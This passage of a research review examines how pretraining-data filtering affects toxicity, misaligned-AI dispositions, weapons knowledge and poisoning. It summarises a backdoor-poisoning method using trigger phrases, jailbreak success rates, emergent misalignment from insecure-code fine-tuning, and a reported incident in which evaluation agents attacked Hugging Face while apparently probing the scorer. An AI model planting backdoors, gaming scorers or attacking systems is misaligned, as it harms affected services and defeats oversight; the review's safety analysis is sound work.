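- Steering, in which they found a direction in the model's internal activations that separates toxic from harmless text, and pushed the activations away from the toxic side while the model wrote.

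The table compares the model trained without 4chan text to the one trained with 10% 4chan text. Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts are sets of prompts for the model to continue, and Perspective scored the continuations from 0 to 100. A higher loss on ordinary web text means the method damaged the model's general ability more.

| Method | Toxigen, 0% | Toxigen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
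|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

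The model trained on 4chan is clearly more toxic than the clean one by default, but any of these methods makes it the less toxic of the two. The DPO result is the most useful for developers, because DPO is a common part of post-training and the two models have nearly the same loss afterwards.

The same steering strength does more damage to the model trained on 4chan than to the clean model, so the two should be compared at similar loss. The model trained on 4chan has a loss of 2.85 under medium steering, close to the clean model's 2.88 under strong steering. At these settings, the model trained on 4chan is much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Its advantage is more consistent under weak steering, where it does at least as well on both sets as the clean model under medium steering, with a lower loss.

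Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to break their safeguards. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time against both models. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the other. The test used only 200 prompts, so this gap could easily be due to chance.

Their explanation is that a model needs a clear internal representation of toxicity before anyone can suppress it. Models store many more concepts than they have dimensions to store them in, so the concepts have to share. If *v*ᵢ is a vector of length 1 that gives the direction of concept *i*, Li and colleagues define its entanglement as

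Eᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, taken over all other concepts *j*.

A concept's entanglement is 0 if its direction is perpendicular to those of all other concepts, and 1 if it lies on the same line as another concept's. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a concept that appeared rarely in the training data was more entangled than the rest. Adding more examples of it lowered its entanglement towards the others' level. By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text may represent toxicity in nearly the same direction as something harmless, so pushing the model away from toxicity would also push it away from the harmless concept.

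The evidence from the language models only partly fits this theory. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of individual parts of each model. On average, the classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the clean one. The difference is small, but the 4chan model had more parts whose classifiers were very accurate, and steering uses only the best 30. The loss figures are harder to reconcile with the theory. If toxicity were less entangled with other concepts in the 4chan model, steering should have damaged that model less than the clean one, but it did more damage. One possible reason is that the same strength setting steered the 4chan model further.

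The amounts tested also limit what a developer can learn from the study about toxic documents that a filter misses. A corpus that is 10% 4chan has far more toxic text than a filter would leave in by accident. At a threshold of 0.95, Longpre and colleagues removed only 2% of C4, so on ordinary web text a change in recall may shift the toxic share by a percentage point or less. Li and colleagues tested no 4chan share between 0% and 5%. Their results make it unlikely that a few missed documents would ruin a model that later gets DPO, but don't show that those documents would improve it.

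In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) also found that removal could backfire, this time with text at its natural frequency. They scored web documents for safety from 0 (harmless) to 5 using two classifiers and kept the higher score, so a document counted as harmless only if both gave it a 0. They chose this rule to catch more harmful documents, but it also mislabelled more harmless ones. Some of the models they tried as scorers were much worse. One gave a 3 to an article about drier summers in a Canadian valley, on the grounds of "Financial Advice and Harmful Activity".

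They then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the data and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model complied with. They measured this after safety training and then fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. The last column gives the average score on nine tests of general ability.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | General average |
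|---|---|---|
| All web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Text scored 0, plus rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The above, plus refusals | 25.1% | – |
| The above, plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Keeping only the safest text raised the attack success rate by five points. Maini and colleagues then added the flagged material back in three rewritten forms, and each addition lowered the rate. A language model rewrote documents scored 1 to 3 to add context. For example, it turned a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Documents scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. The moral education data consisted of those dialogues rewritten as articles.

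Maini and colleagues' explanation is that a model which has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The general average barely changed, so the filtered model wasn't simply worse at everything, which supports their explanation to some extent. The stable average also undercuts their warning that training only on safe text risks losing factual knowledge. But a five-point rise between two training runs is weak evidence on its own. They also compared base models before any later training, and found an attack success rate of 44% for ordinary pretraining and 11% for their full method. They didn't include the model trained only on safe text in that comparison, so its higher rate may appear only after later training.

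The drop from 43.8% to 20.0% after adding good examples is much larger than the five-point rise after deletion, and it came in three steps, all in the same direction. The evidence that adding good examples helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that deletion hurts.

### A filter for misaligned AI

A filter for portrayals of misaligned AI might work differently from a toxicity filter. A model may need some toxic text in its training data to recognise abuse. But if training on portrayals of misaligned AI can make a model misaligned, removing stories about scheming AIs could improve the model's own behaviour, even if it also made the model worse at recognising schemes.

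Tice and colleagues tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They wanted their word list to catch nearly all negative portrayals of AI and most other mentions of AI. To set the list, they labelled 529 documents, of which 230 showed AIs or other intelligent non-humans in conflict with people. They aimed to flag all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. The final list removed 9.30% of pretraining documents and 7.88% of midtraining documents.

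This combines a recall target with a removal budget like the one O'Brien and colleagues used for biology, and it has a similar weakness. Tice and colleagues wrote the list by hand and found many of their labelled documents by searching for science-fiction terms or taking articles from collections on AI safety. Both the list and the test could therefore miss a story that leaves its machine unnamed and avoids the usual vocabulary.

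Tice and colleagues accepted low precision when they filtered with a word list. The words that most often triggered the filter were technical ones such as "machine learning", "transformers" and "neural networks". One deleted document is a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a free course on professional networking, though a guest also says that people would be in "genocidal conflict" with any equally intelligent species. Tice and colleagues consider the list unsuitable for production models and suggest several stages of filtering or a fine-tuned classifier as more precise alternatives.

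Repeats of the remaining documents replaced the deleted ones so that the amount of training stayed the same. The filtered model therefore trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, of which 453.5 billion were distinct.

Filtering made the base model choose misaligned options less often, even though the filter did not use the test questions. On questions based on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, the model picked the misaligned option 45% of the time without the filter and 31% with it. On questions based on a textbook, the rate fell from 40% to 22%.

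The filter's effect on dispositions may be smaller than 14 points, because some of the unfiltered model's 45% score may come from answering by position. Tice and colleagues asked each question with its two options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first one would score exactly 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one position of any they tested. They averaged over eight versions of each prompt and chose prompts with little bias, but this doesn't remove the problem.

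Tice and colleagues also asked the models thousands of questions designed to measure Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, and the filtered model scored higher on these traits than the unfiltered one. They think the filtered model had learned little about how an AI should behave, so its answers were closer to random. If so, the filter removed the model's expectations about AI without replacing them with better ones.

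### Adding good examples

Tice and colleagues got the larger improvement by adding documents. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, they had language models write about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and acts well. These documents made up about 1% of the training data. The table gives the share of misaligned choices with and without the filter. In the last row, the documents appear only in an extra one-billion-token stage after midtraining, where they make up half the data.

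| When the good examples appear | Article questions, unfiltered | Article questions, filtered | Textbook questions, unfiltered | Textbook questions, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.7% | 30.9% | 39.6% | 21.7% |
| Throughout training | 9.2% | 4.2% | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| In midtraining only | 6.0% | 2.3% | 4.3% | 0.8% |
| In an extra final stage | 0.9% | 2.8% | 0.6% | 1.5% |

Adding good examples without filtering anything cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. The rate also fell from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions, for which Tice and colleagues wrote no documents. The second result is stronger evidence that the effect generalises, but it is still modest, because the same AI model wrote both sets of questions in the same format and about similar risks.

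The type of document seems to matter. The documents that worked included research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and fiction, all dealing directly with how an AI behaves when the stakes are high. Tice and colleagues also tried adding only fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give the characters a loyal AI companion, but this worked much less well. They suspect that too much of each story was plot and scenery, or that a model of this size couldn't generalise from a kindly companion to a decision about avoiding shutdown.

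Filtering helped less once the training data included good examples. It lowered misaligned choices on the article questions by five points when the examples appeared throughout training and by about four when they appeared in midtraining. In the final stage, the filtered model did slightly worse than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues conclude that gains this small don't justify the work of filtering and the loss of useful text. The five-point drop, from 9.2% to 4.2%, more than halves the rate, which would be worth having if each misaligned choice did real damage, but most of this gap disappeared after post-training.

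They also trained models on the opposite kind of document, in which an AI chooses the misaligned action. When these documents were spread throughout training, they raised the rate of misaligned choices on the article questions only from 45% to 51%, and had no effect on the textbook questions. Documents of this kind raised the article rate to 67% when used in midtraining alone, and to 74% when used in the final stage. The model trained on them throughout showed the weakest effect, although it saw about ten times as many as the others. Tice and colleagues can't explain this result, which counts against the idea that each additional bad document makes a model a little worse.

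All these results come from questions with two options. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested how the same documents affect a wider range of behaviour. The researchers took a model the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, after ordinary pretraining. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of documents about badly behaved ones. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training, which could have hidden the effect of the documents.

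On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the model trained on good examples was the most aligned and the one trained on bad examples was the least aligned, as expected. The differences between the three models were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three chose the aligned option much more often than Tice and colleagues' models did.

The pattern did not hold on other tests. On five of seven evaluations of chat behaviour, which included tests for deception, blackmail and giving harmful advice, the model trained on good examples and the model trained on bad examples scored about the same. The model trained on good examples did better on blackmail, but the one trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. In agentic tests, where a model carries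 out a task and might secretly break rules or cheat on a coding problem, average scores for the three models didn't differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that training on text about AI alignment, from either side, may make the subject more prominent to the model and help it learn good behaviour later. This would fit what Li and colleagues and Maini and colleagues found about toxic and unsafe text. The explanation is a guess made after the results, which the researchers call preliminary. They also say that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the documents may have come too late in training.

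The two studies agree where their tests overlap but differ on how much those tests reveal. Tice and colleagues treat the two-option questions as a measure of a model's dispositions, while acknowledging that the questions are simplistic. The OpenAI results suggest that a model can change its answers to such questions without changing how it acts on a real task. However, the OpenAI model had reinforcement learning that the others lacked, so the documents may have changed its behaviour at first, with later training overriding the effect.

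Neither result shows how a filter would affect realistic behaviour, because all three OpenAI models had already been trained on the ordinary web, including its usual stories about AI, before the experiment began. But the model trained on bad examples is an extreme version of a model whose filter missed a lot. One stage of its training consisted entirely of 340 million tokens about misbehaving AIs, and its behaviour in agentic tests was no worse on average.

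### How much extra recall is worth

Nobody has trained models at several levels of filter recall to see how the amount of text about misaligned AI affects them, but the results from Tice and colleagues allow a rough estimate. If their filter caught everything, and each harmful document it removed contributed equally to the effect, then raising recall from 80% to 100% would account for a fifth of the filter's benefit. On the article questions, that is about three percentage points without good examples and one point with them. Adding the good examples gave an improvement of 36 points. The assumption of equal contributions is probably wrong, given the odd results with bad examples, but it would have to be very wrong for the extra recall to matter more than the good examples.

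Extra recall also has larger drawbacks than adding good examples. The filter removed 46.5 billion distinct tokens from the pretraining data, many of them from harmless writing about technology, while the good examples added 5.5 billion tokens over the whole of training. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 to generate a billion tokens, so the full set would cost under $3,000, compared with about $35,000 to train each model. With good examples, average scores on general benchmarks after post-training fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%, depending on when the examples appeared, compared with 48% for the filter alone. These differences may be mostly noise, since each model was trained only once.

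For toxicity, the case for high recall is even weaker. A strict threshold makes a base model less toxic, which helps if people will use that model directly. If the model will be post-trained, results from Li and colleagues suggest that some exposure to toxic text makes the post-training more effective. Results from Longpre and colleagues show that removing too much toxic text makes the model worse at recognising abuse and answering questions. A permissive threshold that catches only the most obvious cases, such as the 0.95 setting, avoids most of these problems.

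High recall is easier to defend if the developer doesn't delete what the filter flags. Maini and colleagues deliberately flagged too much, but kept most of it in the training data in another form. If a classifier wrongly gave the article about dry summers a score of 3, the model would still read a rewritten version of it. They also tried marking unsafe passages with a warning tag during pretraining and steering the model away from text likely to carry the tag. Together with the other changes, this reduced the attack success rate to about 8%. Wrongly tagging a harmless page does less damage than deleting it, so a developer who rewrites or tags can justify a much lower threshold than one who deletes.

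Adding good examples can make up for harmful documents that a filter misses, but only for behaviour that someone has thought to write about. The documents that Tice and colleagues added covered the same risks as their test questions, and they barely changed the models' scores on a test of general personality traits. Tice and colleagues therefore leave open the possibility of a narrower filter that removes especially harmful examples of behaviour that neither the added documents nor post-training address. Such a filter would need high recall on a small, well-defined target. Their word list was not built for that, and it deletes most pages that mention a neural network.

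## What a missed document does to the model and to the world

A filter that misses one harmful document in fifty could keep a model from learning a particular weapons method but still leave it thoroughly familiar with abuse. O'Brien et al.'s *Deep Ignorance* suggests a reason in its closing discussion. Precise knowledge, such as a scientific or engineering fact, comes from a small subset of the training documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. Propensities such as toxicity, or a willingness to attempt harmful requests, don't require precise knowledge, so a model can presumably develop them from filtered text too.

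They offer this as speculation about why filtering worked for biology even though Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues had found that removing toxic or unsafe text could make models easier to attack. They also attacked the models from Maini and colleagues. The filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and prompts with a few examples of the unwanted behaviour still worked on them.

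These studies are hard to compare directly. O'Brien and colleagues mainly tested whether a base model knew certain facts, while Maini and colleagues tested whether a safety-trained model complied with harmful requests. None of the studies applied both kinds of filter to the same corpus and compared the results.

Rathi and Radford guess the opposite, that their results on medical knowledge will extend to filters for misalignment, including filters for stories about misaligned AIs. The effect that Tice and colleagues found in base models gives this some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead distinguishes broad domains of knowledge, where filtering seems to work better, from narrower behaviours. That distinction leaves out narrow pieces of knowledge, such as a single production method, which a weapons filter most needs to catch.

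Rathi and Radford also make a point that supports O'Brien and colleagues' case. A model trained without medical text has hardly seen medical words, so it can easily tell a medical question from any other. But the words in toxic text also appear in harmless sentences, so a model trained without any abusive threads still has most of what it needs to write one.

### How many copies get through

Some arithmetic makes the hypothesis more concrete. Suppose that 50 documents in a corpus state a hazardous fact, and that a filter with recall *R* has the same independent chance of catching each of them. The average number of copies left is 50(1 − *R*), and the chance that at least one is left is

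1 − *R*⁵⁰.

Suppose 1% of the documents in the same corpus show some bad behaviour. The last column of the table uses a corpus of 410 million documents, about the size of the one O'Brien and colleagues filtered.

| Recall | Average copies of the fact left | Chance that at least one is left | Share of corpus still showing the behaviour | Documents still showing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
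| 90% | 5 | 99.5% | 0.1% | 410,000 |
| 98% | 1 | 64% | 0.02% | 82,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 5% | 0.001% | 4,100 |

Raising recall from 90% to 98% gives the developer about a one-in-three chance of removing the fact completely. But 98% recall still leaves 82,000 examples of the behaviour, and even 99.9% leaves thousands. A realistic filter can make a common behaviour rarer in the training data, but it can't keep the model from encountering it.

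High recall looks even more useful when a capability depends on several facts. Suppose building a weapon requires ten facts, each stated in its own 50 documents. The chance that at least one document for every fact gets through the filter is 95% at 90% recall and about 1% at 98%. This calculation fails if a single manual contains all ten facts, because missing that manual lets them all through.

Making a behaviour rarer may still help, and an experiment on image generators gives some idea of how much. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, such as violent or sexual ones. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were meant to draw out unsafe images. The share of unsafe output was 16.6% with no unsafe images in the training data, 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, and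 26.4% when 9.6% were.

The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output in a collection of eight million, but 26.2% in a collection of one million. A model trained with a 0.6% share fell about halfway between the results for 0% and 1.2%, so unsafe output seems to rise roughly linearly with the share at the low end. If so, a filter with 90% recall, applied to the collection with 1.2% unsafe images, would leave unsafe output about 0.4 percentage points above the 16.6% measured for a clean collection. A filter with 98% recall would leave it less than 0.1 points above. The higher recall would therefore remove about a third of a point, while the 16.6% would remain even with a perfect filter.

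One would expect that remainder under O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis. It was still 13.6% after Friedrich and colleagues discarded every image that any of four safety classifiers had flagged. The analogy with text is loose, though. The models produced unsafe images mainly when a prompt pushed them to, and only about 1% of their output was unsafe when the prompts were harmless. The experiment therefore measures what a model can be led to draw more than what it tends to draw without that push.

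### When one copy is enough

The surviving copies of a fact matter only if the model learns from them. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) measured how many copies this takes in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. They invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and scattered short documents stating them through the training data of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steeply over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. The main experiments tested nothing between zero and 20 exposures, so they don't show the effect of a single one.

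Research suggests that models often fail to learn a fact from a single exposure. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) reports that partly trained models learned less from seeing new facts once than from seeing them in ten different wordings. After further training, models from near the end of pretraining even assigned the facts a lower probability than before seeing them. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) finds that models forget new facts along a power-law curve, so most of the loss comes early. *Deep Ignorance* does not cover the effect of single exposures.

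A model can learn a fact that appears only a few times in its training data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that the number of times a fact appears strongly predicts whether a model can recall it, but there are exceptions. In *LMEnt* (2025), a model with about a billion parameters learned some facts that appeared between one and ten times and forgot some that appeared more than 1,000 times. The wording of a fact and when it appears in training may explain part of the difference.

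One missed document can also expose a model to the same fact several times. Gaber and colleagues wrote documents of about 20 tokens, roughly a sentence each, whereas a laboratory protocol may return to its main facts many times. Training can also repeat the whole document. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the data to make up for what they had removed, so the models saw some of the missed documents twice. Developers also often repeat scientific text during midtraining because they consider it high quality.

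Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, which is why Rathi and Radford worry about the documents a filter misses when the model is very capable. A single passing mention is probably harmless in the training data of a model with a few hundred million parameters, but it would be unwise to assume the same of a detailed protocol in a frontier model's data.

### When misses cluster

The calculation above assumes that misses are independent, but classifiers tend to miss similar documents for the same reason. A classifier may fail to recognize the vocabulary of a subject, or may handle scanned tables badly. Two filters could both have 98% recall on a corpus with many hazardous facts that each appear in 50 documents. One might miss documents at random, while the other misses every document on one subject in fifty and catches everything else.

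| How the misses fall | Facts with at least one copy left | Facts with at least five copies left | Facts with all 50 copies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 64% | 0.3% | Practically none |
| All in one subject | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If a model can learn a fact from one copy, random misses are worse than clustered ones because they let through at least one copy of most facts. If learning takes twenty copies, random misses do almost no damage, while clustered misses let the model learn one subject in full. Building a weapon requires several facts, which offers some protection, but clustering removes it because all the facts about the missed subject get through together. A developer who knows only that overall recall is 98% can't tell these situations apart and would need to measure recall separately for each subject and type of document.

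Missed documents are likely to cluster by language, because O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English. In small models that Gaber and colleagues trained on both English and Arabic, training on a fact in one language helped with questions in the other only 0.9% as much as training on it in the language of the question. The figure was 5.9% for a model with 7 billion parameters. A model trained on Arabic documents that the filter missed could therefore score near chance on an English benchmark and still answer questions asked in Arabic.

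Experiments on filters have not yet tested the effect of missing whole subdomains. Rathi and Radford added labelling errors at random, which produces scattered misses. *DETER* (2026), a study that combines filtering with training that actively suppresses medical knowledge, lists the effect of missed subdomains as an open question.

### Backdoors from 250 documents

Research on data poisoning seems to contradict the idea that a model's behaviour depends on large amounts of text. In a poisoning attack, someone plants documents in the training data to change that behaviour. One form installs a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger phrase.

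Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more data. They tried to make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250.

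Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. In the example above, a filter with 98% recall leaves a bad behaviour in 0.02% of the corpus, which is more than a hundred times as much. If poisoned documents and ordinary misses affected a model the same way, no disposition filter could be strict enough.

Poisoned documents probably affect a model differently from abusive posts that a filter misses. Every poisoned document pairs the same rare phrase with the same response, and the phrase is never followed by anything else in the corpus, so the model has a simple rule to learn. The missed abusive posts have no trigger in common, and the corpus contains far more examples of people replying civilly in similar situations. The poisoned models also behaved normally without the trigger, so the attack did not change their general disposition.

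A backdoor is in some ways more like a fact than a disposition, because it is precise, it comes from a small set of documents, and the number of copies matters more than their share of the training data. The poisoning results therefore suggest changing the hypothesis slightly. Filtering may depend less on whether the target is knowledge or behaviour than on whether the model could learn it from the rest of the corpus. A few hundred web pages that all describe how one named AI model behaves might have an effect more like a backdoor's, although Souly and colleagues did not test this.

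A filter would not need exceptional recall to stop a poisoning attack if its classifier could recognise the poisoned documents. Removing 60% of 250 documents leaves 100, which was too few for the attack to work. An attacker would have to plant 12,500 documents to have 250 left after a filter with 98% recall. Recognising them is difficult because an attacker can choose text that looks nothing like the material the filter was built to find.

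Souly and colleagues also trained some poisoned models further on clean data, which gradually weakened a backdoor that made the models switch from English to German. They did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic post-training.

### Broad changes from narrow training

Emergent misalignment is a second apparent counterexample. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to give misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises their results: the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

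Fine-tuning on 6,000 pieces of bad code can change a model's general behaviour, but this doesn't show that the 82,000 bad documents left in the earlier example would do the same. The 6,000 examples were the entire fine-tuning set, they all pushed the model in the same direction, and no further training followed that might have corrected it. Documents that a pretraining filter misses are mixed with hundreds of millions of others, and post-training comes afterwards.

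Nadaf's experiments suggest that fine-tuning of this kind activates something the model already has. He gave a 14-billion-parameter open-weight model identical answers, preceded by a description of the speaker as either reckless or cautious. He used the differences in the model's internal activity to find a small set of directions that represent the speaker's character. When he blocked these directions throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When he added them to a model without harmful fine-tuning, up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned.

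This would help explain why filtering does less for dispositions. A model has to represent reckless people to predict what they will write, and novels, news reports and court records are full of them. A filter that removed all such text would remove much of what makes a model useful. However, Nadaf tested only one model, and blocking the directions also stopped it from learning the narrow task. The model had already been through post-training, so his results can't show that pretraining created the directions. His judged answers also did not reproduce the difference between insecure code and the same code in an educational setting.

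*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tests this more directly by varying how much misaligned text a model sees in pretraining and then fine-tuning it on a narrow bad task. It uses artificial tasks, each with an aligned and a misaligned version. When the narrow task was easy, the share of misaligned pretraining data made little difference to how far the misbehaviour spread. When the task was hard, the spread to other areas, relative to the change in the trained task, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as that share increased.

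So pretraining data may influence how easily a model goes wrong later, at least for behaviour that is difficult to learn. But the lowest share tested was 32.5%, far more than even a careless filter would leave behind, so the experiment can't show whether leaving 0.1% rather than 0.02% matters.

### What a missed weapons document adds

A fact that gets past a filter does no harm by itself. Someone has to want to use it, get the model to provide it, and have the skill and materials to act on it. The fact must also be hard for that person to find elsewhere, and most documents a filter misses come from the public web, where the person could read them directly. But a model can also find the right passage, explain it, connect it to other facts and help when something goes wrong.

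In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much this help improves novices' performance. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work through tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, the participants produced a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Half could use only the ordinary internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

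Access to the models made no measurable difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, though this difference could be due to chance. People with models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

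Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from a slight disadvantage to a substantial benefit.

The trial is useful for filtering because it compares having a model with having only the internet. Whatever hazardous text the models had learned from gave novices at most a modest advantage in total, so one more missed document would presumably have added very little. Participants struggled with practical work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models' answers also often included incorrect DNA sequences and materials, which hindered participants as much as missing answers did.

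The trial is less reassuring about people with training, whom it did not include. A novice lacks hundreds of things, so a model that supplies one of them changes little. An experienced biologist might lack only one, and it could be the sort of detail that appears in a handful of documents. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and more recent ones are considerably more capable.

Developers were already more worried than the trial results might suggest. O'Brien and colleagues quote several warnings from 2025. Google DeepMind expected that a version of Gemini might reach the company's critical level for helping novices within months. Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people who have basic technical training obtain or make CBRN weapons. OpenAI also took a precaution, treating ChatGPT Agent as highly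 capable in biology and chemistry.

These statements are compatible with the trial because Hong and colleagues measured the average benefit to novices, while the developers were describing a possibility they couldn't exclude. A weapon that could kill very large numbers of people justifies precautions even if a model is unlikely to make the difference. For a knowledge filter, the harm from a typical miss is probably close to zero, and nearly all the expected harm comes from the few misses that reach someone who would use the information to do harm.

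### Harm without a malicious user

A bad disposition can do harm without anyone intending it, because it is present in every copy of the model, including those used by well-meaning people. If a disposition makes an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) sabotage one additional task in a million, that adds up to a thousand acts of sabotage over a billion tasks. Copies of the model may also fail together, because they share the same tendencies and may encounter the same triggers.

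An incident in July 2026 shows that this concern is realistic. During a cybersecurity evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

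METR's finding does not link the attack to pretraining data. An interest in the scorer could come from reinforcement learning, which rewards models for high scores, or from how the evaluation was set up. The incident is therefore evidence that a bad disposition can cause serious harm without a malicious user, but not that a stricter filter would have prevented the attack.

How much a single miss matters depends on how strongly the document is linked to harm, as well as on how severe the harm could be. A misaligned model with access to important systems could conceivably do as much damage as a weapon, but there is little evidence linking that outcome to a few missed documents. Even the 340 million tokens about badly behaved AIs in OpenAI's experiment did not make its model act worse on average in agentic tests. With weapons knowledge, the link between the document and what the model knows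 is much stronger, and most of the uncertainty is about whether anyone can use the knowledge.

Public reports on incidents such as the one in July, like safety research on deception, are candidates for both filters. The reports help people who are trying to prevent the next incident, but they are likely to end up in the web text that developers collect for later models.

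## What later training can and cannot correct

A filter's mistakes matter less if the developer can correct them in post-training. But customers often fine-tune models for their own purposes, and anyone can train an open-weight model again, so the corrections also have to survive further training.

### Missed portrayals of misaligned AI

Tice and colleagues found that filtering out text about AI cut their base models' misaligned choices on the article questions from 45% to 31%. To see how much of that difference would survive post-training, they fine-tuned every model on the same 2.15 million conversations, about 150,000 of them about safety, and then applied DPO with the same 270,000 pairs of answers. They repeated the questions with different system prompts, which are standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

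| Pretraining data | Base model | After post-training, no system prompt | After, told it is an AI assistant | After, told it is a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 33.5 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 30.8 | 31.4 | 27.7 |
| Unfiltered, good examples throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 12.4 | 9.3 |
| Filtered, good examples throughout | 4.2 | 15.6 | 10.6 | 7.3 |
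| Unfiltered, bad examples throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 26.8 | 20.9 |
| Unfiltered, bad examples in midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 | 46.8 | 42.3 |
| Unfiltered, bad examples in an extra final stage | 73.5 | 45.7 | 47.5 | 42.6 |

Without a system prompt, the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models shrank from 14 points to 4 because the unfiltered model improved by 10 points while the filtered model's score stayed the same.

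That comparison makes post-training look better than it was, because the questions for the base models began with a statement that the model was an AI. The closest match among the post-trained results is the condition where the system prompt includes the same statement, and there the gap is still almost 10 points. Adding that prompt raised the unfiltered model's rate by six points and the filtered model's by less than one. On the textbook questions, it raised the unfiltered model's rate from 29% to 39% and the filtered model's from 25% to 26%. One would expect this pattern if the unfiltered model had learned from the web that AIs behave badly and post-training had hidden that expectation without replacing it.

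Even so, the remaining gap limits how much harm a few missed documents could do, because the unfiltered model saw everything the filter would have caught. If each harmful document contributed equally, missing a fifth of them would raise the rate of misaligned choices by about two points after post-training. With good examples in the training data, it is unclear whether the filter helps. Its effect after post-training ranged from three points better to two points worse, depending on the system prompt.

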